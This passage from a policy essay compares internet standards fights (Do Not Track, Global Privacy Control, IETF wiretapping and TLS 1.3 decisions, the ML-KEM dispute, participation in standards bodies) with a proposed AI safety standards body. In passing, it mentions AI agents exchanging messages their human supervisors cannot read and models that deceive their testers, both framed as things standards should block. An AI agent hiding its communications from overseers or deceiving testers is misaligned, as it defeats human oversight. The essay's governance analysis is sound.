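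The definition of tracking also affected competition between companies. The final version of *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines it as collecting data about a user's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing the data outside the context it came from. A context includes everything that one party controls, and companies with a common owner and an obvious group identity count as one party. A company that owned both a search engine and a video site could therefore combine what someone did on the two without "tracking" them, but an independent advertising network that followed the same person between two unrelated sites would be tracking. The definition matches what many users expect, but it favours the largest companies.

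They also fought over the default. In 2012 Microsoft, which had left third-party cookies on in the 1990s, announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal unless the user turned it off. Advertisers objected that a setting users hadn't chosen didn't express their preference. Roy Fielding of Adobe, one of the standard's editors, wrote a patch that made the popular Apache web server ignore the signal from that browser. The final text required browsers to leave the setting off until the user made a choice, as the critics had wanted. This was nearly the reverse of the 1997 cookie rule, which protected people who never opened their settings.

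In September 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance left the W3C's Do Not Track group. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reports that the group's co-chair, the law professor Peter Swire, had also left and doubted that it would succeed. The W3C polled participants on whether to stop. Consumer Watchdog says that Microsoft was among those who wanted to continue, and the work went on under three chairs from Intel, CDT and Adobe.

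The group finished its technical work by setting aside the hard part, which was deciding what a website must do to comply with the signal. Fielding and Singer explain that their document covers how to send the signal but not how to comply with it. A website could name a set of compliance rules that it claimed to follow. Doty and colleagues offered one such set, but nobody had to choose it. The IETF had also separated policy from technical detail to finish its cookie standard, but it put the policy back before publication.

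By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). The group had by then turned to European privacy law, hoping websites would use the system to manage the consent the law required, but too few did. On 17 January, Jia (2019) announced on the W3C's behalf that the group was closing because "adoption has not proceeded". Its main document became a Note, which the W3C doesn't endorse as a standard.

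Apple removed the Do Not Track setting from Safari the following month. Websites can use a browser's settings, including an unusual choice about Do Not Track, to tell one visitor from another (University of Oxford, 2020). Turning the setting on may therefore have made people slightly easier to track.

### Global Privacy Control

A group of privacy organisations, publishers and browser makers tried again in October 2020 with Global Privacy Control. It works in almost the same way, through a header that the browser adds to each request, but it signals a narrower demand, that the website not sell the user's data or share it with other companies for targeted advertising. The supporters didn't need to agree on what "sell" and "share" meant, because California's legislature had already defined selling, and voters added a definition of sharing that November.

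California also requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid request. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. Colorado has required companies to honour it since July 2024, and several other states have similar rules.

The browser makers have been slower this time. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offer Global Privacy Control, but as of 2025 Chrome, Safari and Edge had no such setting, so their users had to install an extension. A California law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to include a setting of this kind from January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2024, partly because it would also have applied to phone operating systems.

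Most websites ignored Do Not Track even though all the big browsers supported it. Global Privacy Control has support from fewer browsers, but it has already cost a company money because the law in some places requires companies to honor it. Its success is still modest, since the signal has no force in many places and doesn't stop a large company from profiling people on its own services. But it shows that a legislature can require companies to obey a good technical signal that engineers designed but couldn't enforce themselves.

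### Would AI developers be easier to bind?

If SAFA goes ahead, its three founders will both write the rules and build the products, much like the companies on WHATWG's Steering Group. This helps because they know what is practical and are unlikely to do what the IETF did with cookies, which was to publish a standard that browser makers did not intend to follow.

They could easily make the opposite mistake and write down only what they already do. That made sense for the cookie standard because programmers needed an accurate description. A safety standard that only describes current practice gives the public no extra protection, although it might restrain a newcomer with weaker practices. Once SAFA publishes its first standard, outsiders could compare it with the founders' existing safety frameworks to see whether any of the three would have to change anything.

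Customers may have more power over AI developers than website owners had over browser makers. In 2004 an online shop couldn't stop supporting Internet Explorer, because nine out of ten visitors used it. A business that builds on an AI model can often switch to a competitor's by changing a little code and repeating its tests. Switching gets harder once the business has spent months adapting its software to one model's behavior, but it's still easier than persuading the public to change browsers. An AI developer that ignored a respected safety standard could lose business quickly.

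That would require customers to care, and the browser market suggests that few people will go to much trouble over a harm they can't see. Individuals have always been able to change browsers for free. By 2025, Safari had blocked third-party cookies for five years, but Chrome still had about two thirds of web use. This isn't a clean test of what people want, because Chrome comes installed on most Android phones.

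Easy switching can also put careful developers at a disadvantage. If one company delays a model for safety tests, or blocks more requests as a safeguard, its customers can move to a rival that does neither. This strengthens the temptation to skip in the safety game.

Kristol's explanation for the failure of the cookie rule suggests looking at who pays. Browser makers earned nothing directly from the people that third-party cookies tracked, but AI developers charge many of their users. They therefore have a commercial reason to fix a model that leaks a customer's files or gives a company bad legal advice. They have less reason to protect people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped carry out. SAFA's members will probably find it easier to agree on standards that protect customers.

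AI safety standards should be easier to carry out than Do Not Track in one respect. Do Not Track depended on thousands of websites and advertising networks to honor the signal, and most of them had no part in writing the standard. A frontier developer can test its own model before release without anyone else's cooperation, and a regulator would have only a few companies to watch.

Under California's SB 53, developers can choose their own standards, much as websites could choose their own compliance rules under Do Not Track. The threat of fines makes SB 53 stronger, but a developer can limit its exposure by promising little. Global Privacy Control avoids this problem in the states that back it, because state law there specifies what a company must do when it receives the signal. To do the same for AI, legislators would have to specify which tests count or name a body they trust to decide.

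## Where the IETF held to a public-interest norm

The IETF gave way over third-party cookies, but it has been much firmer about surveillance. In 2000 it refused to build wiretapping into its protocols, and in 2018 it removed a kind of encryption that banks wanted to keep. These decisions count against the view that consensus bodies only approve what industry already wants.

### The wiretapping debate

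In 1999 an IETF working group was designing protocols for phone calls over the internet. A 1994 US law required telephone companies to ensure that police could tap their networks, and equipment makers expected similar demands for internet calls. When the question of wiretapping came up in the group, the IESG, which approves IETF standards, decided that the whole IETF should settle it. On 11 October it invited everyone to join a new mailing list called Raven.

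In its opening message, the IETF gave some good arguments for helping with wiretapping. If it refused, an industry consortium or another standards body would presumably write the missing part, and the IETF might lose control over its own technology. The IETF might also do the job more safely than anyone else, for instance by ensuring a reliable record of who had used the tap.

The IETF's argument over wiretapping lasted four months and ran to thousands of messages, according to a WIRED report quoted in ICIR's collection of papers on the IETF's history. The opponents won, and in RFC 2804, published in May 2000, the IETF (2000) said it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Wiretapping laws differ from country to country, so a body with authority in one country is better placed to meet them. A tap would also make protocols more complicated, which tends to make them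 less secure, and somebody would have to stop criminals from using it. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was right or wrong.

The worry about misuse was reasonable. In 2004 and 2005 intruders took over the interception software in Vodafone Greece's network and listened to the prime minister's phone.

But RFC 2804 didn't stop anyone from building taps, and the IETF encouraged companies to publish their designs so that others could check them. Cisco later published its system for lawful interception as an RFC. The IESG added a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs belong to a vendor and not to the IETF. The IETF's refusal kept wiretapping out of the shared standard and put very little burden on equipment makers.

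### Mass surveillance as a technical attack

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency and its allies were collecting internet traffic on an enormous scale. That November the IETF's plenary meeting in Vancouver agreed that this collection was an attack on internet users. The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014) describes RFC 7258, the document that formalized the decision six months later.

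*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) uses "attack" in a technical sense. A spy agency and a criminal gang that copy the same traffic exploit the same weakness, so an engineer can treat them alike without judging their motives. Threatpost quotes the IETF as calling this its "technical assessment". Under the policy, designers should make mass surveillance harder or more expensive where they can, and be ready to explain how they considered it. They should also avoid making networks unmanageable, which companies soon complained about with TLS 1.3.

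Several later standards followed this policy. When someone types a web address, their computer first looks up where the site is. For decades, computers sent these lookups in plain text. In 2016 and 2018, the IETF published ways to encrypt them. QUIC, a transport protocol it published in 2021, encrypts much of the connection information that TCP leaves visible.

Even after RFC 7258, the group writing HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's main protocol, couldn't agree to make encryption compulsory and left it optional in 2015. Chrome and Firefox then supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so most websites that wanted the extra speed had to encrypt anyway. It's hard to say how much RFC 7258 influenced the browser makers, because they had their own reasons to dislike surveillance after Snowden.

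### Why TLS 1.3 dropped the old key exchange

Before a browser and a server can encrypt a connection with TLS, they have to agree on a secret key without revealing it to anyone listening. In the older method, RSA key exchange, the browser makes up a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. Anyone who records the traffic and gets the server's private key, even years later, can decrypt all of it.

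Diffie–Hellman key exchange can avoid this. With tiny numbers, and with 23 and 5 as values that everybody knows, it works like this:

1. The server picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17.
2. The browser picks its own secret, 3, and sends the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10.
3. The server works out 10⁷ and the browser works out 17³. Both divide by 23 and get the same remainder, 14, which they use to make the key.

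An eavesdropper sees only 17 and 10. Real connections use much larger numbers, or an equivalent calculation on elliptic curves, so that nobody can work back to the secrets with today's computers. If both ends choose new secrets each time and then delete them, a later break-in can't reveal old traffic. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. But if the server uses 7 as its secret for every connection, which is known as static Diffie–Hellman, anyone with a copy of that number can decrypt any of those connections.

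The TLS working group dropped RSA and static key exchange from its draft in 2014 and published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. EFF notes that forward secrecy had been optional in earlier versions. *NULL and psk_ke don't don't don't* (2023), a proposal to the IETF, points out that TLS 1.3 still allows one method without forward secrecy, for two ends that already share a secret.

Many banks and other large companies relied on the old weakness to monitor traffic inside their data centres. They copied the traffic to equipment that decrypted it with the server's private key. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2018) gives their reasons as legal compliance, troubleshooting and detecting attacks such as malware or data theft. Without a reusable key, they would have to collect keys from each server or intercept every connection, which could require a lot of new equipment.

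A US banking group did not ask the IETF to keep RSA until September 2016, about two years after the working group had removed it. In 2017 the cryptographer Matthew Green and several co-authors proposed a compromise in which a company's servers would use static Diffie–Hellman and share the key with its monitoring equipment. Critics objected that a government could demand the same key, and that the person using the browser would not know the key had been shared. A second proposal would have required the browser to opt in. At the IETF's London meeting in March 2018, the chairs found no consensus to work on it.

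As with EME at the W3C, the procedure favoured the side that didn't need a new agreement. The banks wanted the TLS group to take on something new, which required consensus, so their opponents only had to prevent consensus.

### Taking the proposal to ETSI

The people who wanted static keys then turned to ETSI. Companies can forum-shop among standards bodies, much as litigants pick the court most likely to rule their way. In October 2018 ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 called Enterprise TLS (eTLS). *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018), the eTLS specification, describes the removal of RSA and static Diffie–Hellman as one of TLS 1.3's significant changes, but eTLS brought static Diffie–Hellman back. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* complained that the IETF, with its open process, had spent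 more than a year on the idea without even agreeing to start, while ETSI had finished a standard in about the same time.

Moving the work to ETSI wasn't necessarily improper. A company owns its data centre and may have a legal duty to monitor what happens there, and the IETF had said in RFC 2804 that other bodies could deal with wiretapping. But Boing Boing reports that ETSI also tried to spread its variant, eTLS, by asking NIST, the US standards agency, to delay new guidance on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead.

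The IETF objected most strongly to the name, which suggested that the body responsible for TLS had approved the variant. In July 2017 it had made the same complaint about an earlier ETSI project, pointing out that it held the copyright in the TLS specifications and controlled changes to them (IETF, 2017). ETSI renamed its variant Enterprise Transport Security.

The IETF couldn't stop companies from reusing Diffie–Hellman secrets. RSA key exchange needs support at both ends, so it disappears once browsers drop it. But a server can reuse its Diffie–Hellman secret on its own, and a browser can detect this only by storing the server's public key and checking whether it appears again. *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman* (Gillmor, 2018) proposed that browsers refuse such connections, but the draft expired in 2019. NIST has since tested a related method for monitoring inside company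 networks, in which the reused keys expire after a limited time.

### Encryption without a fallback

The TLS group has recently had a much harder case, because a powerful enough quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman and decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, is designed to resist quantum computers, but cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in it. Browsers and servers can therefore use a hybrid, which combines an ML-KEM secret and a Diffie–Hellman secret to make the key, so an attacker has to break both. The IESG approved this hybrid on 18 June 2026, according to the record for the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*.

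The dispute is about a separate document that describes how to use ML-KEM alone. Its leading opponent is Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed the elliptic curve used in the classical half of the hybrid. Bernstein and other critics argue for keeping the second layer because it adds almost no overhead and protects everyone if ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw. Bernstein also distrusts the NSA's support for the document, since spying on communications is the agency's main job.

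Supporters reply that nobody has found a basic flaw in ML-KEM and that some buyers must follow security rules that call for it alone. Running one method is also simpler than running two. Huitema (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, stresses that the IETF already prefers the hybrid, which it put on the standards track and marked "recommended" in the public registry of TLS options. The standalone version would be an informational document without that mark. Dukhovni (2026), in the same discussion, thinks that people who choose ML-KEM alone simply need a stable description of how to use it.

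In April 2025 the chairs asked whether the group should adopt the draft, and declared that it had consensus to do so. Bernstein, on cr.yp.to (2025), counted 20 people in favour, two conditionally in favour and seven against. A later official count was 23 in favour, six against and one ambivalent. In *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, one participant answered Bernstein by citing Resnick's point that a group doesn't have to accommodate every objection. But Bernstein denied that the group had properly answered the objections.

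Bernstein appealed to the IESG in August. In its response to the *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found that the responsible Area Directors had followed procedure, and it declined to rule directly on the adoption. Bernstein appealed again in October. The IESG (2025) complained that the appeal contained text that broke its rules on contributions, and an Area Director then reviewed the adoption call and sided with the chairs. Bernstein filed another complaint in December and refiled it in January as *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026). The argument had become personal by then, and on cr.yp.to (2026) Bernstein quotes one Area Director as writing that perhaps dozens of participants and IETF leaders "are all corrupt and only djb is right".

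Ordinary objections delayed the draft, though the appeals didn't stop it. After the first call for final comments, in November 2025, the chairs found no consensus to publish the text as it stood (Salowey, in *WG Last Call*). After a second call in February 2026, they asked for more changes. The third call opened on 24 June. Salowey (2026), one of the chairs, listed as improvements that the hybrid now had its "recommended" mark and that the group had agreed to forbid reusing the same key material across TLS 1.3 connections. Three other standards bodies, including 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards, had also asked for a published reference.

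On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how the chairs had weighed the responses. Salowey answered that the emails were public and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis".

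Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the group reached a defensible answer but faults the counting, because a chair who publishes a fraction ought to explain it. That criticism seems fair, since Resnick wanted chairs to explain why each objection had failed, and a percentage doesn't show this. Gutmann (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, goes further and says that the IETF now in effect decides by vote, and that both sides tried to stack the vote.

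The whole IETF could comment on the draft until 13 August (IESG's *Last Call*). In a security review filed the day before, Melnikov (2026) had no concerns about sending it to the IESG for a decision.

Whether the IETF has weakened its norm depends on how people interpret the result. The IETF recommends the safer option and doesn't require anyone to use the other. But Tanja Lange, another cryptographer who opposed the draft, expects readers to treat any RFC as an endorsement, regardless of its status in the registry. In 2000 the IETF refused to write a wiretapping standard even though others were likely to write one. With ML-KEM, people argued for publishing because products and buyers already existed.

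### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Browser makers and large websites wanted TLS 1.3, partly because it also made connections faster, and the banks that objected didn't make browsers. The IETF therefore held to its norm against some companies with the help of others. Netscape and Microsoft gave the cookie rule no such help. SAFA's three founders could help it uphold rules they all support against other companies' objections, such as a requirement to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They are less likely to help with a rule that would delay all three of them.

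The surveillance norms also worked mainly by leaving things out of standards. The IETF didn't have to make anyone spend money to follow RFC 2804, and a company that wanted to keep using RSA key exchange could stay on TLS 1.2 for a while. Most AI safety standards involve extra work, such as testing a model, monitoring it or holding back its release. Leaving a dangerous ability out of a standard would achieve little, because a developer can train a model with that ability without the standard's support, much as a server can reuse a key without it.

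Refusing to standardize a feature could have more effect in protocols for AI agents, where both ends usually have to support the feature. For instance, the designers could refuse to add a way for agents to exchange messages that their human supervisors can't read. Two companies could still agree on a private extension, but they would have to persuade everyone else to support it before it was much use.

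The IETF's engineers already thought of eavesdropping as a flaw to fix, so people with different politics could agree on RFC 7258. AI researchers share some such values, and few would defend a model that deceives its testers. They agree much less about how long to delay a useful model because of a small chance of disaster. The argument over ML-KEM suggests that shared values don't settle such questions even among cryptographers, since both sides wanted secure connections but disagreed about how much backup protection to require.

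AI developers would find it easier than the banks did to turn to a more lenient standards body, because SB 53 lets them pick their own standards. SAFA could protect its name, as the IETF did, by stopping developers from claiming its approval for a weaker test, but it couldn't stop them from using that test.

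## Who takes part and whose voice counts

Anyone may join an IETF mailing list, but some participants have more influence than others, as the chairs' tally of established participants in the ML-KEM dispute suggested. Researchers have tried to find out who has the most influence by counting emails, drafts and employers, and an anthropologist spent three years studying the IETF from the inside.

### Who writes the IETF's drafts

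Khare, Karan and colleagues, in *The Web We Weave*, collected 2.1 million messages that almost 45,000 people sent to the IETF's public lists between 2000 and 2019. They linked two people whenever one replied to the other, then measured how often each person was on the shortest chain of links between two others. If Ana has exchanged messages only with Ben, and Ben has also exchanged messages with Carla, the chain from Ana to Carla runs through Ben and raises his score. In each year from 2010 to 2019, the top 10% of people on this measure wrote between 32% and 42% of all drafts.

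Working groups adopt only about a fifth of Internet-Drafts, so the figure reflects who proposes work more than who gets it approved. Khare and colleagues therefore tried to predict which drafts a group would adopt. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the draft authors' positions in the email network scored 0.655, and those based on their employers scored 0.605. A draft was more likely to be adopted if one of its authors worked for Cisco, AT&T or Juniper, and less likely if one worked for China Mobile. This might be favouritism, or authors with more experience might know what a group will accept. The study can't separate the two, and most of the variation had other causes.

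The IETF has become less dependent on its core. In 2000–2004, removing the top 5% of participants would have cut the main network of correspondents by more than half. By 2015–2019, the same cut required removing the top 15%. Joining the core takes longer than it used to, and people who join typically stay for at least six or seven years.

In the year before they first became chairs, 87.5% of IETF working group chairs, who judge rough consensus, were already among the top 20% on the mailing lists. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) reports that chairs grew from 6% to 10% of active participants, while their share of the conversation rose from 25% to 35%. Their share of participants grew proportionally faster than their share of the conversation, probably in part because more groups now have two or more chairs.

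### Employers, fares and visas

IETF participants speak for themselves, but somebody usually pays for their time. Khare and colleagues identified the 915 best-connected draft authors of 2015–2019. Ten organisations employed 342 of them, and about 253 worked for four network equipment makers (Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper). Authors from different organisations wrote 3,083 joint drafts in those years, up from 772 in 2000–2004. This gives some support to Mueller and Yoo's hope that rival companies will keep one another in check, but the four equipment makers may well agree with one another about a rule that would raise equipment prices.

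*Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) tracks participants' employers from 2001 to 2023 and shows a gradual shift from North American organisations towards European and Asian ones. The number of participants fell, while their concentration among organisations stayed roughly the same. Zhang and colleagues could identify an employer for only 41% of participants, so these trends are approximate.

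In the IETF's 2025 survey, 53.3% of respondents came from business, 22.2% from academia, 9.2% from civil society and 8.3% from government. About 81% were men. Respondents may differ from the 8,590 people who took part in the IETF that year, and a respondent who follows one mailing list counts the same as a full-time standards engineer.

Attending IETF meetings in person can be expensive. The early rate for the July 2026 meeting in Vienna was $1,180 before tax (IETF, 2026), and there are three meetings a year. Attending all three at that price would cost more than $3,500 before flights and hotels. Online attendance cost $335, but the IETF waives that fee for anyone who asks, without checking whether they need the waiver.

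Free online access hasn't removed the barriers to taking part for people who live far from the usual meeting venues. *Mapping the Gap* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that only 0.24% of RFCs have an African co-author, and lists language, travel costs and visas among the barriers. Under the formal rules, a person who can't get a visa loses very little say, because working groups make their final decisions by email.

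### What happens in the corridor

*Changing Minds and Machines* (Cath-Speth, 2021) shows what people lose when they miss the informal conversations at IETF meetings. Cath-Speth followed human rights advocates at the IETF from 2017 to 2020 and carried out 65 interviews. Engineers said they spent their days at meetings writing code, but much of the time they were talking in corridors and bars. People with a new proposal would buy drinks for anyone willing to comment on it, and guests at one invitation-only gathering for people working on IPv6 were each expected to bring a bottle of Scotch.

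Drinking together in the evenings helps engineers build working relationships. One of Cath-Speth's interviewees said that an engineer at Comcast with a network emergency can call someone at Verizon, a fierce competitor, and get help because the two have drunk beer together. But some of the women interviewed found a room of hundreds of drinking men uncomfortable or unsafe, and they couldn't easily build the same connections elsewhere.

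An engineer's employer also affects how seriously others take an argument. If someone from Google says the company already delivers all its video over a protocol, or someone from Cisco talks about routing, people listen more carefully. The engineer who described this thought it reasonable, and it partly is, because Google knows how a protocol behaves under very heavy traffic. A human rights group can't cite that kind of experience, even if it is right about what a protocol will do to dissidents.

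In one case, advocates objected to a document on checking the identity of people who register domain names, because governments could use the checks for censorship. An engineer urged the working group to ignore their text as "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction from the working group's purpose", and refused to discuss it further. Under Resnick's account of rough consensus, a group could not dismiss an objection that way. This was one participant's email, not a ruling by the chair, but an advocate who gets a few such replies may stop sending objections.

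The IETF's guide for newcomers warns that participants can be "surprisingly direct, sometimes verging on rude". Many engineers defend this. "If we become too sensitive, we cannot have the arguments we have to have," one told Cath-Speth. Another said the IETF couldn't explain to the whole planet why each bad idea was bad, so it was useful for newcomers to have to make an effort. Blunt criticism probably finds flaws in protocols, but it also filters people by how much rudeness they will tolerate, which has little to do with whether they have noticed a flaw.

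Cath-Speth belonged to a network of public-interest technologists at the IETF, so the thesis is closer to the advocates' view than to the engineers'. It explains well how people get pushed out, but it can't show how many left for this reason. *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (Cath 2026), a later chapter by the same researcher, argues that the problem now matters for regulation too, because the EU increasingly leaves standards bodies to work out the details of its laws.

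Mark Nottingham, a long-standing IETF participant, worries less about what large companies do inside the process. *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2026) argues that competitors, independent experts and civil society examine these companies' proposals closely, and that the companies' real power is to refuse to implement a standard. Nottingham once heard an engineer from a very large technology company announce that its product would not support a specification, implying that the group needn't bother with it. The cookie rule is good evidence for this view. But influence inside the process and the power to refuse can work together. If most of a group's members work for companies that might refuse to implement an idea, they can drop it before any company has to refuse publicly.

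### Buying a seat at the W3C

The W3C bases its membership fees on a member's type, income and country. During the EME dispute, a large American company paid about $77,000 a year, and a small company or a charity paid about $7,900. These fees didn't keep either side out. Netflix was already a member when it helped propose EME in 2012. EFF joined in 2013 and the film studios' trade association in January 2014, and each of the three had one vote.

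Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, used the W3C's public records from July 2024 to count each organisation's representatives in its groups. Twenty of the 397 organisations supplied half of the representatives in chartered groups, which include the ones that write standards. Representation was much less concentrated in the groups open to non-members, perhaps because the W3C's membership fee favours large organisations.

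Google had 693 representatives across all W3C groups, three times as many as Microsoft, which had the second most. The W3C then had roughly 380 members, about a fifth of which had nobody in any group. Companies with more than 250 employees made up about 42% of the members that took part but supplied 69% of those members' representatives. A language model sorted the organisations by type and was right for 87% of the 60 that were checked, so these shares could be off by a few points.

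A company with 693 representatives still has one vote, but the W3C seldom votes. Xavier and colleagues suggest that a large team can make a position look more popular than it is, and can coordinate its work across groups. They also found that the W3C is more a collection of separate projects than a single arena. Most members put more than half of their representatives into one topic, such as accessibility or payments, so a small organisation can have influence in a small group. It would have a harder time in the groups on core browser technology, advertising and privacy, where the browser makers and advertising companies concentrate their people.

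Few people take part in both the W3C and the IETF. According to Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026), people who also participate in the IETF send around 20% of messages at the W3C but write only about 5% of its documents.

### The boards of the AI bodies

The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, has the inequality written into its charter, and members pay more for a higher tier. It is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The table uses figures from Bucknall and colleagues to compare the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board with those of two other foundations within the Linux Foundation: the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts software for running services in data centres, and the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a popular toolkit for building AI models.

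| Members | Agentic AI Foundation | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One seat each, with at most eight members | One seat each, no cap | One seat each, no cap |
| Gold | One seat between them | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Four seats for technical leaders, users and elected developers | Two seats, one of them for associate members |

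The eight platinum members are Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have held these places since the foundation started, and because of the cap no one else can buy one unless a current member leaves. If the board decides by simple majority, the gold members' representative can change a result only when the platinum members split four to four. A second committee, which oversees technical direction, has one seat for each platinum member and no others. The universities in the associate tier have no seat on either body.

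For the first three years, platinum members that have contributed projects can also veto changes to the charter, including an increase in the cap. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. MCP itself has two lead maintainers, who serve for life, and only they may propose changes to how it is run. At the IETF, by contrast, 20 eligible participants can petition for a randomly chosen committee to consider removing a leader, who is removed if three quarters of the committee agree.

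Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anybody of abusing this power. A small group can move quickly, but that doesn't explain why PyTorch, which also has a lead maintainer, lets a large majority of its core maintainers remove that person. It also doesn't explain why users have no seat. The CNCF, by contrast, has a separate advisory board for organisations that use its software without selling it.

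Europe's AI standards committee, JTC 21, is formally less exclusive, because it works through national standards bodies and no company can buy a seat. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, counted 143 committee members and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies.

That share is close to the business share in the IETF's survey, and some of it is unavoidable, since people who build AI systems tend to work for companies. The count also groups together companies that want different things. A hospital software firm that buys a model would want thorough documentation from the developer, who might not want to provide it. But national delegations can hide a company's influence, because an American firm with offices in several European countries can supply experts to several national bodies. The votes would then appear to reflect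 the views of different countries even if one company's staff had written much of the text.

SAFA has not settled its membership, so it could still avoid these arrangements. But its founders are already among the eight platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, so the foundation's charter is an obvious one to copy.

### Drawing lots and paying critics

A lottery like the one that selects the IETF's nominating committee reproduces the gaps in its pool of volunteers. If 9.2% of the volunteers came from civil society, the same share as in the IETF's survey, the chance that none of them would get any of the ten places would be about 0.908¹⁰, or 38%. SAFA would gain even less from a lottery, because a draw among the employees of three developers would only decide which employees ran it. Lotteries become useful once a body has a large and varied membership.

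Paying civil society groups to take part would widen the range of participants. The EU already subsidises organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in European standards work. These organisations can comment on JTC 21's drafts, but only the national bodies can vote.

One paid advocate can follow only a small part of the IETF's work. In 2025 it had 138 active working groups, and people sent nearly 144,000 messages to its mailing lists, or almost 400 a day. An advocate has to guess which groups will matter, while a company like Cisco can put someone in each group that affects its products. SAFA would presumably be small enough for two or three well-informed critics to follow everything. They would need contracts that the founders couldn't end and access to test results, because critics who depend on the companies for money might soften their criticism.

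The developers would also need a reason to admit outside members. Nottingham suggests that competition regulators could presume that a company isn't behaving anticompetitively when it adopts a specification from a high-quality open process. AI developers have complained about antitrust law, so they would value this protection. If regulators offered it only to bodies whose outside members can see the evidence and publish objections, SAFA's founders would benefit from admitting members who might challenge them.

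### A veto for every class

All of these measures still allow a majority to outvote the people it has let in. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants, which would prevent this. Suppose a body of 100 people is considering a rule to keep developers' incident reports secret, and all 15 civil society members object while everyone else agrees. The rule would pass a majority vote by 85 to 15, but it would fail under Mueller and Yoo's suggestion because the civil society group had not agreed to it.

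| Class | Members | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Business customers | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Academics and officials | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Civil society | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole body | 100 | 85 | 85% |

With 85% in favour, the rule would easily pass a two-thirds vote. An IETF chair could also declare rough consensus, provided somebody had answered the objection properly. If the body instead required two thirds of each class, the rule would fail because nobody in civil society supports it, and its 85 supporters would have to change or drop it.

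But developers get the same power. Suppose the next proposal would bar developers from releasing a model until outside testers have finished. Ten of the 40 developers and all 60 of the others support it. With 70% support, it would pass an ordinary two-thirds vote, but the class rule blocks it because only 25% of developers are in favour. If SAFA treated its three founders as a class, any two of them could stop a proposal that everyone else wanted.

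Each extra class with a veto makes agreement less likely. If each class independently has a 10% chance of rejecting a proposal, four classes will all accept it 66% of the time (0.9⁴), but eight will do so only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Small groups would still ask for their own class to get a veto. Somebody would also have to decide which class a professor with an OpenAI grant or a charity funded by Google belongs to.

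A veto is most useful to people who are content with what happens if nothing passes. When no frontier AI standard passes, developers usually carry on as they are, so the class rule would protect civil society from bad standards but wouldn't help it get good ones. A legislature could change this by setting a strict default, such as a government test for every frontier model, that applied until all the classes agreed on a replacement. Developers who blocked the replacement would have to take the test.

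## How long consensus takes

Giving more groups a veto gives them more ways to delay a standard, which weakens one of the main arguments for standards bodies, that they are faster than regulators. Mueller and Yoo argue that a standards body can "potentially respond more promptly" than an agency because it can start a new group without a legal mandate or the worry that a court will stop it. But they concede that standards bodies end up recreating many of an agency's slow procedures, because those procedures make the result legitimate.

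### How commerce slowed the IETF

The economist Timothy Simcoe used the IETF's public archives to time 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 (*Standard Setting Committees*, 2010; final version in the American Economic Review, 2012). Drafts that became Proposed Standards took an average of 774 days, or just over two years, from first version to last. The average rose from 490 days for drafts that first appeared in 1993 to 1,002 days for those from 2001.

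The internet became commercial in those years. About half of the IETF's participants came from companies in 1993, and over 80% did by 2001. A group working on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL, which were competing for that market at the time.

Groups full of companies might also have been slow because they had harder technical problems. To separate the two explanations, Simcoe measured commercial stakes with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of the email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net. He then compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same steps as standards, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

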